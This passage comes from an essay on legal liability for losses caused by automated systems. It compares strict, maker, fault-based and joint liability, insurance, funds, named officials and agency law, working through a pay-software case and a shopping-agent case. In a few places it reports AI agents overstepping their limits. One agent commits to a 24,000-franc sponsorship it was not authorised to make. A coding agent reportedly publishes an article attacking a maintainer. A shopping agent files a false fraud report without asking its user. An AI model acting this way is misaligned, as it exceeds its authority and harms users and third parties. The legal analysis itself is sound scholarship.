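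The European Parliament proposed a rule of this kind in 2020. Operators of high-risk systems would have had only one defence, an extraordinary event beyond their control. Operators of other AI systems would have escaped liability if they proved they had taken proper care. The proposal also capped compensation for economic losses at 1 million euros for each operation of a system, and reduced each victim's payment proportionately if total losses exceeded the cap. In the earlier example, a timekeeping rule costs 2,000 workers 550 euros each, or 1.1 million euros in total. If a court treated the whole year's deductions as one operation, each worker would get 500 euros. But it is doubtful that the proposal would have covered these workers at all, because it required "significant immaterial harm" that led to a verifiable economic loss, and being underpaid may not count as such harm.

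Bertolini's proposal would leave out many people whose earnings depend on automated decisions. It covers only high-risk AI, so it would probably apply to bonus software that learns but not to a fixed formula, and a shopping agent is unlikely to qualify. Bertolini set this limit because the legal definition of AI is broad enough to include a smart toothbrush, so a second rule for all other AI would be vague and might gradually replace ordinary tort law. That is a fair concern about AI in general, but it matters less for pay, where lawmakers could write a rule that covers any software that calculates what a worker earns, whatever technology it uses.

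### Should the maker pay instead?

A maker can often fix a fault once for all its customers. Suppose 200 delivery firms use the same bonus software, and each makes 140 bonus decisions a month. If every firm checks every decision at 5 euros each, together they spend 1.68 million euros a year. The maker might find and repair the import fault for 50,000 euros.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes legal scholars who favour holding AI companies liable for defective products and for unjust enrichment, under which a company must hand over profits it made unfairly at other people's expense. Both rules are meant to make safer design more profitable. *Operational Agency* (2026) considers agents that start other agents. It argues that if the developer built the system so that users can't see what these sub-agents are doing, the developer can't use a user's failure to stop them as an excuse, because that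 failure is a predictable result of the design.

Bertolini doubts that liability has this effect on makers. The study finds no evidence that the EU's 1985 product liability rules led companies to invest more in safety, although safety regulation and concern for reputation did matter. Few victims went to court and even fewer won. A defender of maker liability can reply that a rule under which victims seldom win was unlikely to change companies' behavior much. The finding also has little bearing on pay errors, because neither the old rules nor the new ones cover purely financial losses. Still, nobody has shown that maker liability prevents such errors, and the case for it rests on reasoning like the arithmetic above.

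A more practical difficulty is that makers don't fully control how their systems are used. The vendor can't do much if the operations director sets the threshold at 900 deliveries or switches off a warning about missing scans. Unjust enrichment doesn't fit Case A well either, because the firm has the courier's 600 euros and the vendor earned only its usual fee.

### Dividing the loss

Dividing responsibility by fault seems fairest, since each party pays only for its own failings. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes using an agent's interaction log, the record of what the user asked for and what the agent did, to find where the agent departed from its task. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised it to contact people,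 but not to spend that much.

Yao sorts interactions into three kinds. If the user controls each step, the machine is only a tool, and ordinary product law applies. If the user sets a goal and the agent works out how to reach it, or the user follows the agent's advice, courts can borrow from the rules on contractors and professional advisers. If the agent changes its aims or takes unapproved steps without checking with the user, Yao compares it to an employee who leaves his delivery route on personal business. Employers are often not liable for what happens on such a detour, and Yao would look instead to strict product liability, which would place responsibility on the maker.

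Another of Yao's cases is close to Case B. A software maintainer rejected a contribution from a coding agent, and the agent reportedly published an article attacking him. Its operator had given it wide freedom and had not read the article before publication. In Case B, the shopper's instruction to deal with whatever came up could be read as permission to report fraud. But the agent chose to do so without asking him, which on Yao's approach counts in the shopper's favour.

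Disputes under this rule are expensive to settle. An expert who charges 150 euros an hour uses up a 600-euro claim in four hours, and the AI company probably holds the log. Yao would require makers to keep logs that investigators can use and to build agents that check with the user before departing from the task. That would make disputes cheaper, but somebody would still have to interpret the log and argue about percentages.

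Dividing losses can also weaken the incentive to prevent them, as calculated above, depending on how courts set the shares. If a court puts all the fault on whoever should have carried out the 5-euro check, that party has a strong incentive to do it. For this to work, the court has to know which check was reasonable and whose job it was, and the parties have to be able to predict its decision.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI, so that a victim can collect the full damages from any one of them. They worried that mock jurors had shifted some of the machine's share of the blame to its user, who often has less money than the company behind the machine. Nevada and Oregon normally make each defendant pay only its own share, but they already apply joint and several liability to some kinds of pollution.

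Suppose an AI company is responsible for 30% of the losses and a user who can't pay is responsible for 70%. If liability is divided by fault, the check saves the company 2.70 euros, which is less than the check costs, so the company doesn't carry it out. Under joint and several liability, the company bears the whole loss, so the check saves it 9 euros and is worth doing. If both can pay, however, the company can recover the user's 70%, and the check again saves it only 2.70 euros.

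The main objection is that small AI companies could face ruinous bills for other people's carelessness. Nguyen and colleagues accept that this may slow innovation, but think the stronger incentives to prevent and insure against harm justify it. They don't measure either effect. They also point out that their rule doesn't help victims if jurors shift blame from the machine to the victims. The rule could also make a shopper who was 10% at fault pay all the damages if the AI company went bankrupt, so it would be better to limit the rule to businesses.

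Bertolini criticizes joint and several liability for a different reason. It helps once a court has decided which parties are liable, but with complex AI the hard part is often finding out what caused the loss.

### Insurance and compensation funds

Under compulsory insurance, the affected person gets paid even if the party at fault has no money. The European Parliament's 2020 proposal would have required it for high-risk systems. *The Agent Economy* recommends starting with liability for the person or company behind an agent and gradually adding insurance. The insurer would pay the victim and then recover the money from whoever was liable. Agents would also have to put up a cryptocurrency deposit, which they would lose if they did damage.

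Insured people may take less care, depending on how the insurer sets its prices. In the earlier example, expected losses are 12 euros per decision without the check and 3 euros with it. If the insurer charges everyone 12 euros, nobody gains by checking. If it charges 3 euros to firms that check and 12 to the rest, a check that costs 5 euros saves 9 in premiums. However, the insurer has to be able to tell which firms really check, and a supervisor's signature under 140 names would be poor evidence of that.

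A compensation fund goes further and pays people who can't find anyone to claim from. The European Parliament suggested one in 2017 to cover damage caused by uninsured robots. Suppose AI agents make a million purchases a year on a marketplace and file 100 false reports, each costing a seller 200 euros in profit. A levy of two cents per purchase would cover the losses, though not the staff who check the claims. A levy that small would give AI companies almost no reason to improve their agents, unless companies with worse records paid more.

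Funds therefore work best where other rules fail, for example when a seller can't trace a false report or an employer goes bankrupt.

### Who has to explain?

None of these payment rules gives the courier an explanation. An insurer can send him 600 euros without knowing why his scans disappeared. Someone can also owe him a full explanation but no money. On Kiener's view, so many people may owe him an answer that he would not know whom to ask first.

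Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, suggest that before a country deploys autonomous weapons, one senior commander or politician should accept responsibility for whatever the weapons do, as a condition of holding office. They do not endorse using such weapons. They compare accepting this responsibility to signing a blank cheque. An official too worried about the consequences to sign has a good reason not to deploy the weapons.

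Champagne and Tonkens argue that an official who signs to accept responsibility for a machine is not a scapegoat, because the official consents and gets the prestige of the office in return. They call this "vouching for" the machine. If someone forces the official to sign, responsibility passes to whoever applied the pressure. They also think people will be less willing to sign after a few disasters, which would make it harder for governments to keep replacing each disgraced official with a new one.

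A harder problem is that their official accepts blame and punishment as well as a duty to answer. Blame implies that someone did something wrong. A signature can't turn an accident into wrongdoing if the official took every reasonable precaution, and a careless official is to blame whether or not they signed. The proposal works better if the official accepts only a duty to answer.

In Case A, the operations director could sign a statement before the software goes live, promising to explain any disputed bonus and to order a recount where necessary. This would take little time or money, and it would protect the supervisor, who might otherwise be the only person named on the list. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the same imbalance in AI agents, where the person who approves the last step can be blamed but the designer of the part that failed is not. The firm could undermine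 this rule by having a junior clerk sign, so the person who signs needs the authority to change or stop the software. A director who expects to explain the same fault to forty couriers also has some reason to fix it, even if her employer saves money by leaving it.

### What an agent should tell strangers

The seller in Case B first needs to know whom to ask. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, look for an answer in the law on human agents, people who act on someone else's behalf. That law protects third parties as well as the person the agent represents. An agent who doesn't reveal that he represents someone may have to honour the deal himself, and an agent who exceeds his authority may have to compensate the third party. But if the person he represents made him look authorised, that person bears the risk. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that without such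 rules, people could keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the bad ones.

Riedl and Desai want developers to train AI agents to disclose that they are AI and whom they represent. They also want agents to be loyal to their users, for example by not steering them to a more expensive shop that pays the AI company. Riedl and Desai expect courts to view companies favourably if they adopt such practices voluntarily. eBay, for instance, spent almost $20 million a year on trust and safety, including efforts to stop counterfeits, which helped it win a case brought by the jeweller Tiffany.

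The comparison with human agents has limits, as Riedl and Desai acknowledge. A human agent who oversteps can be sued or fined, while software can't. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems can't be agents in the legal sense. It quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thinks agency law stops being useful where AI's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble. One reply, which Riedl and Desai mostly follow, is to use agency law to guide the design of AI agents and leave the question of who pays to other rules.

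Even as a guide, it suits buyers and sellers better than bystanders. The shopper's agent dealt with the marketplace, not with the seller it accused. A duty of loyalty would not help the seller either, because a loyal agent puts the shopper first, within the law. Disclosure would help, because a label and a contact address on the agent's report would tell her where to complain. She would still need another rule to get any money.

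### Where the proposals disagree

| Proposal | Does the affected person get paid? | Is there a reason to prevent errors? | Does anyone answer for what they couldn't control? | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the delegator | Yes, if it can pay | Strong, if most victims claim | It pays for faultless errors, but without blame | Low |
| Liability for the maker | Yes, if the law covers the loss | Strong for design faults, weak for customers' settings | It may pay for customers' choices | Medium |
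| Division by fault | Only from those who can pay | Weak if the shares are small | Rarely, if the evidence is good | High |
| Joint and several liability for careless parties | Yes, if one of them can pay | Stronger if the others can't pay | Careless parties may pay for others | High |
| Compulsory insurance or a fund | Most reliably | Only if careful firms pay less | No | Medium, but high for small claims |
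| A named official | No | Some, if the official has authority | Not if the official only has to explain | Low |
| Duties of AI agents to third parties | Not directly | Some | No | Low |

In Case A, strict liability for the delegator gives the best result, and contract law already comes close to it. Under maker liability, the vendor would pay the courier 600 euros while the firm kept the 600 it owed him. If division by fault replaced his contract claim and a court put 70% of the fault on the vendor, he would have to collect 420 euros from a company he had never dealt with. Joint and several liability for careless parties would give him nothing if both companies had been careful. The contract claim gives the firm no reason to look for errors, so lawmakers should add a duty to recalculate everyone's pay after a fault and a surcharge on late payments.

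In Case B, strict liability for the delegator gives a worse result. The seller would have to find the shopper, who may not have the money and may never have known about the report. The AI company profits from the service, can insure itself, and can make its agent ask for confirmation before accusing anyone. It would be better for the company to pay, unless the shopper asked for a false report.

Lawmakers would first have to let the seller claim compensation for a purely financial loss. They would also have to consider that an AI company that pays for every false report may stop its agents from filing any, including honest ones. That would do little harm, since shoppers could still report fraud themselves. A milder rule would make the company pay only for false reports that no person had confirmed.

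Bertolini's test of control and benefit explains the answers in both cases, even though they seem to call for opposite rules, one for delegators and one for makers. The delivery firm runs and profits from the bonus software, and the AI company runs and profits from the shopping agent. If the shopper had instead downloaded free software and run the agent on his own computer, he would be the operator, because no company would control it from day to day. Making him pay would then be reasonable, but the seller might still have to rely on insurance or a fund to get her money.
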